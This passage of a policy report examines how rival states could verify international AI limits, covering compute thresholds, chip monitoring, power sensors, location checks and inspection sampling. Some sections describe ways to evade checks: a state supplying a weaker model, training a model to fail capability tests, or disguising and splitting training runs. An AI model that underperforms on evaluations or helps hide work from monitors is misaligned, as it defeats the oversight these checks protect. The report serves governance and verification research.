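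This is the best evidence that national control has limits. The US government could order Anthropic to restrict Mythos, but about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, anyone could download a model with comparable results on these tests. If Britain now banned Kimi K3.1 Pro, law-abiding British companies would stop using it, but a criminal in another country could keep a copy and use it to attack them. The institute has called the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

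Governments can still use the delay between closed and open-weight models. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Testing restricted models therefore gives governments some warning of the capabilities criminals will soon have, and a few months to fix weak systems.

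The developer's own government can do more, because it can act before the release. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, China could stop a release that no other country could undo. Other countries would depend on China's judgement. Such a ban would also have drawbacks, since open-weight models let people run AI privately and study its safety. Moonshot argues that they also help organisations secure older software that gets little attention.

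### The case for national action

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so two national laws could cover most of the industry. A treaty among 190 countries would take far more work and might cover few additional developers. But both countries would have to pass such laws, and they are the two most worried about falling behind each other.

Other governments have some influence over companies that want to sell in their markets. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the *Brussels effect*. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) explains that companies often follow EU rules even where those rules have no legal force, because they do not want to lose access to a vast market. Foreign governments may then copy the rules. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that have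 to meet EU rules will lobby their own government to impose the same rules on their competitors.

The EU wrote its AI Act to reach foreign companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the act covers companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and AI whose output people use in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company could try to avoid the act by placing a human decision-maker between a foreign AI system and its European customer, then arguing that the customer received a human's decision rather than AI output.

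Evidence that the AI Act is changing companies' behaviour abroad is thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still follow the language of GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act had left "only faint traces", and only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly. These findings give no reason to assume that the act will repeat GDPR's success abroad. They don't show that it has failed there either, because the study predates the Commission's power to enforce the act against model providers, and privacy policies are unlikely to show whether companies have changed their safety testing.

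The Brussels effect should also be stronger for safety tests than for rules about features, because a company can block a feature in one country and leave it on in another, as happened with Grok. If the Commission makes a developer test whether a model can help people make biological weapons, people in Kenya who use the same model benefit too. The developer could avoid the test by keeping the model out of Europe, but would lose European sales.

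Copying EU law may not help a country that cannot enforce it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that European rules may not suit the economies, social norms and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. Vergnolle notes that even the EU is under American pressure to scale back enforcement against online platforms.

New York and Illinois have followed California's law closely, which shows that legislators can spread a rule without a treaty. But all three are in one country, so this is only modest evidence that rival countries would copy each other.

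Countries that control the supply of advanced chips can also slow foreign developers that they cannot regulate. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia GB300 chips. He also accused the company of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable. If both allegations are true, Moonshot got around the chip controls and also benefited from computing that Anthropic had paid for. Chip controls cannot stop a model from spreading once its weights are public.

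National rules can also be quicker. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December, about a year after the Grok scandal began. Just Security favours international action but accepts that conventions can take decades to negotiate and implement.

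National rules are not always much faster to make than treaties. Governments agreed on the nuclear notification convention within five months of Chernobyl, while the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The stronger argument for national rules is that a government can correct its own law without asking other countries. If a safety test becomes useless after a year, a regulator can replace it, but changing a treaty that names the test may require every party's consent.

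### What one state can do at each task

States can do much of the testing of AI models on their own. A state with enough skilled staff can test any open-weight model and many closed models that companies offer to the public. Other countries can also use many of its results. But a state cannot examine a foreign company's internal models unless the company or its government cooperates.

Incident reporting depends more on cooperation from other governments. A state can require reports from developers that do business there, but it cannot make another government share what it knows. Just Security proposes agreements under which a regulator that finds a serious AI harm would notify its counterparts abroad, who would have to respond using their existing powers. Countries could sign these agreements without creating a new treaty body.

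Some states can enforce AI rules more effectively than others. The United States and China can act against nearly every frontier developer, and the EU can threaten to shut companies out of a market they want. A country with a smaller market can block a service, as Malaysia and Indonesia did, but a large company may be able to do without that country's customers. No country can enforce its rules against every copy of an open-weight model held abroad.

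The claim that national action is insufficient is most convincing for verification. Katzke and Futerman expect that satellites and other intelligence could easily detect the huge data centres needed for a superintelligence project, which would give a rival state some confidence without an agreement. But a photograph does not show which model a data centre is training, or whether anyone has tested it. The rival state needs the other side's cooperation to check that reliably.

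## Choosing a limit that other countries can check

Rival states have to agree on what to check before they can check each other. They have no reliable way to verify a rule that bans the danger directly, such as "no model that can help a novice make a biological weapon". The eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) largely rely on controlling computing hardware instead.

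### Why a capability is hard to check

A trained model is a file of numbers, and you can't tell what it can do from the file's size or the building that holds it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could infer roughly how capable a widely used model is from its economic or military effects. They expect cyber operations and AI research, both of which would worry a rival, to be harder to spot.

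So the inspector has to test the model, and the state being inspected wants it to do badly. Companies that submit models to Britain's AI Security Institute usually have the opposite incentive, because they also want to sell those models as capable. A state could hand over a weaker model, train the real one to fail on certain subjects, or remove an ability and restore it after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could not treat every change as cheating, because developers already change models between outside testing and release for ordinary reasons.

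Secure hardware could solve part of this by confirming that the model in service is the same file as the one tested. Scher and Thiergart think this check is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. But a matching file does not show that the model performed as well as it could in testing, or that the state has no better model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that tests have revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

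The test can also expose secrets. A good test of biological weapons ability covers the steps where attackers usually fail, so a government that sees the questions learns what its rival knows and which topics to train the model to avoid. If the inspectors want to retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, they need much deeper access, and a foreign intelligence service could use that access to steal the model's parameters.

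Even with a perfect test, the two sides would have to agree on a failing score. The leading American companies have not agreed on one among themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' published thresholds for cyber risk. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

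Anterola and colleagues try to translate such thresholds into expected yearly harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the harm triples to $60 million. A test score helps estimate the success rate, but the number of attempts depends on who can get the model.

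The real inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set any number for biological risk.

### Five things a treaty could limit

| Limit | What an inspector would look at | How a state could evade it | Harmless work it would also restrict |
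|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, power use, records of training runs | Hidden or scattered data centres, false records, copying a stronger model | Any large model, including one for medicine or translation |
| Capability score | Results of agreed tests | A weaker substitute, deliberate failure, later changes | Vaccine research and cyber defence that need the same skills |
| Deployment or access | Published weights, public services, customer lists | Secret internal use, front companies, resold accounts | Outside safety research, small firms, foreign universities |
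| Required safeguards | Filters, refusal rates, monitoring records | Switching safeguards off after the visit, or retraining the model | Legitimate requests that filters block; most open-weight publishing |
| Banned uses ("red lines") | Products, contracts, testimony from insiders | Secrecy, or another name for the same use | Permitted work close to the line, such as authorised hacking tests |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks and compute thresholds set out what developers must do as capability rises, but include little about who may obtain the capability. It proposes filling this gap with access limits, using the same thresholds to sort users into tiers. However, an inspector checking another country's compliance would need customer lists, and a government could get around the limits by registering its military hackers as a software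 firm.

Safeguards have a similar problem, because the state under inspection may control them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a *red line* as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, gives examples that differ greatly in how easily outsiders could check them. One would stop AI systems from deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human, which an inspector could check in public chatbots by using them. Another would ban weapons that kill without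 meaningful human control. Inspecting a drone would not show whether it complies, because the same drone might operate with or without a human decision.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions possible bans on AI in nuclear systems and in military research, but leaves the detection of forbidden deployment to future work.

### What a compute limit measures

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

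training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software corrects it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. For 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is

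6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also fall between the two, according to estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

An inspector can convert a limit on computing operations into a number of chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 percent of its peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites with that many chips, mainly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, if nobody tried to hide them.

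The treaty proposals that limit training compute set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A lower limit prevents more of the dangerous models, but more states and companies can break it undetected. With a limit of 10²⁴, a violator would need only 1,000 chips running for a month, and the cooling equipment would look like a hotel's or a hospital's.

A violator could also split a training run across many clusters. The simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* predicts that 101 clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring under one draft treaty, could together match GPT-4's training compute.

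That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), exempts safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. But a violator could falsely claim the exemption, so inspectors would have to check that a large training run labelled as a driving model was not training a general-purpose one.

### Why the number drifts away from ability

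Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less training compute each year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by Anson Ho, estimated that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold yearly reduction, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate of sixtyfold.

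If an ability takes *C* operations today and that number falls by a factor of *g* each year, developers can reach the ability within a limit of *L* operations after log(*C*/*L*) ÷ log(*g*) years. The table uses Ho's central estimate of *g* and the two ends of his range.

| Yearly gain | Time until an ability that takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ today needs less than 10²⁵ | Time until an ability that takes 10²⁶ today needs less than 10²⁵ | Limit needed in two years to catch what 10²⁵ catches today |
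|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 months | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 3 months | 1 year | 10²³ |
| 50× | Under 2 months | 7 months | 4 × 10²¹ |

At the central estimate, it would take about three months before a model as capable as the 200-billion-parameter model could be trained without reaching the EU's limit. A treaty could lower the limit to keep covering such models, but after two years a violator would need only about 100 H100s for a month to train one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits in a 12-metre container.

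*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured improvement in algorithms came from a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a small covert project would gain less than the table suggests. The evidence is weak, however, because the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to training runs 100,000 times larger.

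Distillation weakens the link further because the count for the new model leaves out the compute that trained its teacher, the stronger model it learned from. Ho's newsletter gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the original's training compute. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the total, but the inspector would then have to find out where the new model's training text came from.

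Reinforcement learning causes a different error because it happens after the model has learned from its original training text. Someone who applies the formula only to that text leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on this later stage, with a smaller model. Compute still matters, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

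Ansari found that the training-compute thresholds in the EU, Britain and a revoked American order do not count the compute used to run a model. He suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

A limit on run-time compute would be hard to enforce because a single harmful task needs so little. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so an attack of 100 million tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the model took as much compute as 450,000 such attacks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines training and run-time compute, but the developer cannot know in advance how much run-time compute each user will choose.

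A fixed compute limit misses some dangerous models, and it also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A regulator can't use one limit for long both to single out the most advanced models and to catch a particular dangerous ability, because the first requires raising the limit over time and the second requires lowering it.

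The EU reduces the damage by only presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A company above the line can argue that its model doesn't, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model that took only 10²⁴ operations to train. This flexibility works because the Commission can demand evidence from the company, whereas two rival states would have to persuade each other that an exception was justified.

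Negotiators could set a limit relative to the best current models instead of a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. That definition would stay current as models improve, but states could apply it only if they knew how good the best model was, and a rival might keep that model secret. It would also miss a specialised biology model with poor general scores.

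### Limits on AI that builds better AI

AI that does AI research could speed up this drift. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. He argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes, which makes it hard to decide which step a law should forbid.

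American politicians have proposed bans, but none is law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had clear rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would set a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and make international agreements an aim of American policy. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

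Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the Sanders–Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The bill instead bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that people already use.

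Supporters can reply that the bill is meant to pause advanced AI, so its effect on current frontier models is not necessarily a drafting mistake, and that the new agency could settle the details. But people who could face prison need to know what the law forbids before the agency decides. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" confined to recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. A narrower bill would answer much of the complaint about reach, but it would make the missing definition of that term more important. A company could comply with a ban on fully automatic research by having an employee approve every step without reading it, while a ban on any use of AI in AI research would cover ordinary coding assistants.

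Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the result of the process instead of defining the process itself. They would fit a trend to past AI progress and treat a model that clearly breaks the trend as having crossed the threshold. Outsiders could do this for public models without seeing how a company works. But the measure would miss secret models, and it would detect faster progress only after it had begun. The measure may already be relevant. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research.

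A simpler proposal appeared on Willison's blog (2026). The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. The second-placed company could then use the model to overtake the first, so the frontier could still advance, despite the proposal's claim that it would stop "by definition". To check compliance, a foreign inspector would also have to know what every engineer at the leading company was using.

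The draft superintelligence treaty would go further and restrict research, both on frontier AI and on anything that could undermine verification. This could slow the algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for a dangerous model. But it would also restrict academics whose work has peaceful uses, and inspectors would struggle to find a better algorithm that existed only in a researcher's notes.

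A compute limit might restrain self-improving AI without requiring a definition of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the best new methods help only in very large training runs. If so, automated researchers would still need those runs to make fast progress. Ho considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

### What negotiators could use now

Of the five kinds of limit, only those on public conduct can be fully checked by other countries today. If two states agreed not to let their companies publish models above a set score on cyber capability tests, each could download the other's open-weight models and test them without asking permission. Testing could prove a violation but not undo it. As in any serious test, the score would have to account for fine-tuning and extra attempts. States could check promises about public chatbots in a similar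 way.

A high compute limit, around 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, can be partly checked now if states admit inspectors to their large data centres. To reach 10²⁶ in a month, a violator would need 100,000 H100s running at the same speed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that large would be hard to hide, though they cannot rule it out. Checking capability limits on secret models, safeguards on a state's own systems or bans on automated AI research would require methods that do not yet exist or that rivals have no reason to trust.

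A compute limit would therefore have permitted ESM3, whatever that model could do, and would stop a company from training a very large but harmless model. A treaty could reduce both problems by using the limit to decide which models to test rather than which to ban, but testers would then face all the difficulties of checking a capability. The limit would also need frequent revision. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, even a limit that the parties update every January will be ten times too high by December.

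## Checking whether another country keeps the limit

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Before they can design inspections, both need to know how much hardware it would take to break the agreement.

### How many chips a violation takes

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 32,000 chips. The table gives the figures for other limits. Its power figures are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

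| Limit | Chips needed in 90 days | Power they draw | Chips needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | 79,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | 790 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | 79 |

Satellites are much better at finding data centres that use more than 10 MW of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below it. At a limit of 10²⁶, satellites would probably reveal a site that broke the limit in 90 days, if nobody had disguised it. A state willing to wait a year would need only 7,900 chips, just under the size that satellites reliably find, so inspectors can't check only the largest sites.

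### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, covering both declared and hidden computing. They recommend using several layers so that if one fails, the others can still catch a violation. The layers also protect each other. For example, a whistleblower could report tampering with a chip or a sensor.

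| Layer | What inspectors get | Who puts it in place | What it could catch | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of the code, data and models used | Chip designers and manufacturers | False or missing work records | Potentially everything the chip does | Early versions exist, but a state could probably break them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data chips exchange | Inspectors and the host country, using devices both have examined | Work that does not match the declaration | Parts of models and user data | Needs years of development |
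| Sensors, with re-running of work | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals, plus selected work records | Inspectors and the host country | Undeclared work on known chips | How busy a site is; models and code, if the re-running is insecure | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The host country and inspectors together | Any violation that staff know about | Trade secrets, if staff disclose too much | Possible at short notice |
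| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Inspectors | Stories that do not match | The same | Possible at short notice |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked records | Each state's own agencies | Any violation | Whatever the agency can steal | Already in use |

The on-chip layer gives the most detailed view. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of how each model was made. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their combined secret data, without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But one side has to trust hardware the other may have designed, and such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a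 laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If inspectors found a flaw that nobody could repair, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of this problem because they are separate devices, which both sides can design for security and take apart to check. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so an inspector can compare a sample of the traffic with what the declared work should produce. But a tap can't capture all the traffic unless it reaches the links between individual chips, which manufacturers often build into the same package as the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster instead.

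Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that would not require reading the traffic. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the updates that thousands of chips exchange while training one. They think this would take only small changes to existing equipment, plus physical access to install and monitor it.

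Sensors reveal less about a model than taps do, and inspectors could attach them to existing chips. Their main drawbacks are limited precision and the number needed. Putting one on every chip would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Putting one on each rack of servers would be cheaper, but measurement error could then hide a small violation.

The three personnel-based layers depend on how many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it falls to 18 percent. A government could reduce it further by watching those people, and fewer people would need to know if AI did more of the engineering.

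Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly meet inspectors in person and see some of what their employer has declared. Someone who knows the declaration is false can then say so, and because the meetings are routine, attending one would not single that person out. Interviews could also expose a false declaration, since a person who means to lie may contradict a colleague. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

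Intelligence agencies can gather evidence about a state that refuses to cooperate. But they may be unwilling to explain how they got it, and then other countries cannot judge whether an accusation based on it is true.

### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a country joins the agreement with 3.2 million AI chips. It first declares where they are, who owns them and what work they have done. Declaring locations has a precedent, because during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The records of work are much more sensitive because they contain models and training methods.

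Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and install tamper-evident cameras to show whether any chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start doing this immediately. Inspectors can also check for hidden rooms while new buildings are under construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities.

The next step, *compute accounting*, compares the work the chips could have done with the work the country declared. Over 90 days, 3.2 million chips could perform about 10²⁸ operations at 40 percent of peak speed. If the country declared 9.95 × 10²⁷, the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ is too little for a violation. But the limit is 10²⁶, or 1 percent of the total, so the error in the national total has to be smaller than that. At a single site with 100,000 chips, a violation would take about a third of the capacity, so much less precise sensors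 could detect it.

A country could still lie about the work it declares, for example by describing a prohibited training run as weather forecasting. Inspectors can re-run pieces of the work to see whether they get the same results, but they can't re-run everything, so they choose records at random. If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of 299 has just over a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹).

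The required sample size depends on how large a violation is relative to the country's total computing. The table assumes that every record covers the same amount of work.

| Chips in the country | Limit | Share of its work that a 90-day violation takes | Records to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 10²⁶ | 10% | 29 |
| 3.2 million | 10²⁶ | 1% | 299 |
| 3.2 million | 10²⁵ | 0.1% | 2,995 |
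| 3.2 million | 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Spreading the false records over many sites does not change these numbers if inspectors draw their sample from one national list. If they sample each site separately, they have to repeat most of the work at each one. A small site with 1,000 records, ten of them false, still requires a sample of 258 records.

Checking a false record helps only if the inspectors recognise that it is false. If re-running exposes a false record half the time, they need to check 598 records instead of 299. They also need a way to detect records fabricated to pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

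The computing is manageable. If each record covers 10²¹ operations, 1,000 chips could re-run 299 records in about nine days. Finding a place to do it is harder, because the host country won't send its best models to a rival's computer. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that inspectors supply and run inside a building whose exits the host country controls. The host could check that only the agreed information, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

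To find chips that the country never declared, which these checks would miss, inspectors can start with sales records, because few companies are involved in making advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only when a country joined the agreement.

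That initial search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips like the one in this example would be enough for about 31 violations at once. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, and nobody suggests that one state has hidden them all.

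Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which use power day and night, unlike most offices. But factories and cryptocurrency miners also use power steadily, and officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States alone. The number of data centres to check also grows quickly below 10 MW. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW.

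Splitting a violation among small sites makes each one harder to find but gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose 32,000 chips are divided among ten sites, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding each site. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the same chips are divided among 32 sites, each with a 1 percent chance of being found, it is 28 percent. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that finding one site doesn't affect the chance of finding another, which isn't quite true, since one informant might know about all of them.

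A state with a secret cluster may still want to use its declared chips, because they provide most of its computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a state that does prohibited research in secret and then uses a monitored cluster for the large training run. Checks at declared sites can therefore expose some violations that begin elsewhere.

When a result looks wrong, inspectors would normally ask for an explanation first, and could then demand closer access to one site or a temporary halt to its work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a stricter rule for chips that inspectors cannot check with enough confidence. The owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

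### What researchers have demonstrated

The most detailed recent experiment tested power sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Software learned what the current looked like during permitted work and flagged anything different. The chip was allowed to idle or run a finished model (*inference*), but not to train one.

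The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted work, usually within about three seconds. Two earlier prototypes from 2026 had instead learned from labelled examples of training. They identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but one detected as little as 43 percent of the training when it was disguised in a way that its examples did not include.

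These are very good results for one chip in a laboratory, but they do not show that the method would work in a large data centre. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 32,000 monitored chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. A large training run should trigger many alarms together, so inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, but that would also need testing.

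The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the operator runs some training during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign of failure. Leaving out a type of permitted work is easier to notice, because the monitor then usually raises constant alarms. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the recording. They can also run a known training job afterwards to check whether the monitor detects it, but this reveals only some failures.

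Checks on a chip's location are closer to use. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main weakness, because another computer could then answer in the chip's place.

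The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, reports that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a commercial product that helps customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* notes that Google uses similar systems. But companies tracking their own chips have no reason to deceive these systems, so the systems have not been tested against the deliberate evasion that treaty checks would face.

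Outsiders can already monitor large data centres without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company documents, and has located facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. But it chose facilities that are large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so its success is weak evidence that the same methods would find a site a government is trying to hide.

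### What is still a proposal

Hardware that could give rival states confidence about how chips are used is mostly still at the design stage. One design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and could then be fitted to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends this kind of enclosed processor for international checks. For domestic rules, where companies are more likely to cooperate, it suggests using the counters already in chips.

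The US Congress is considering a more limited measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling. It would require exporters to use some method of detecting whether advanced chips have reached a prohibited country. The options include location signals, company attestations and inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 14 times the number in the 90-day example.

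Industry groups oppose the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could give hackers a new way into the chips. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company never put it in writing.

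The details of the Chip Security Act could make it weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gave the government up to a year to impose the requirement and listed "periodic" inspections as one way to satisfy it. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The same applies to inspections under a treaty.

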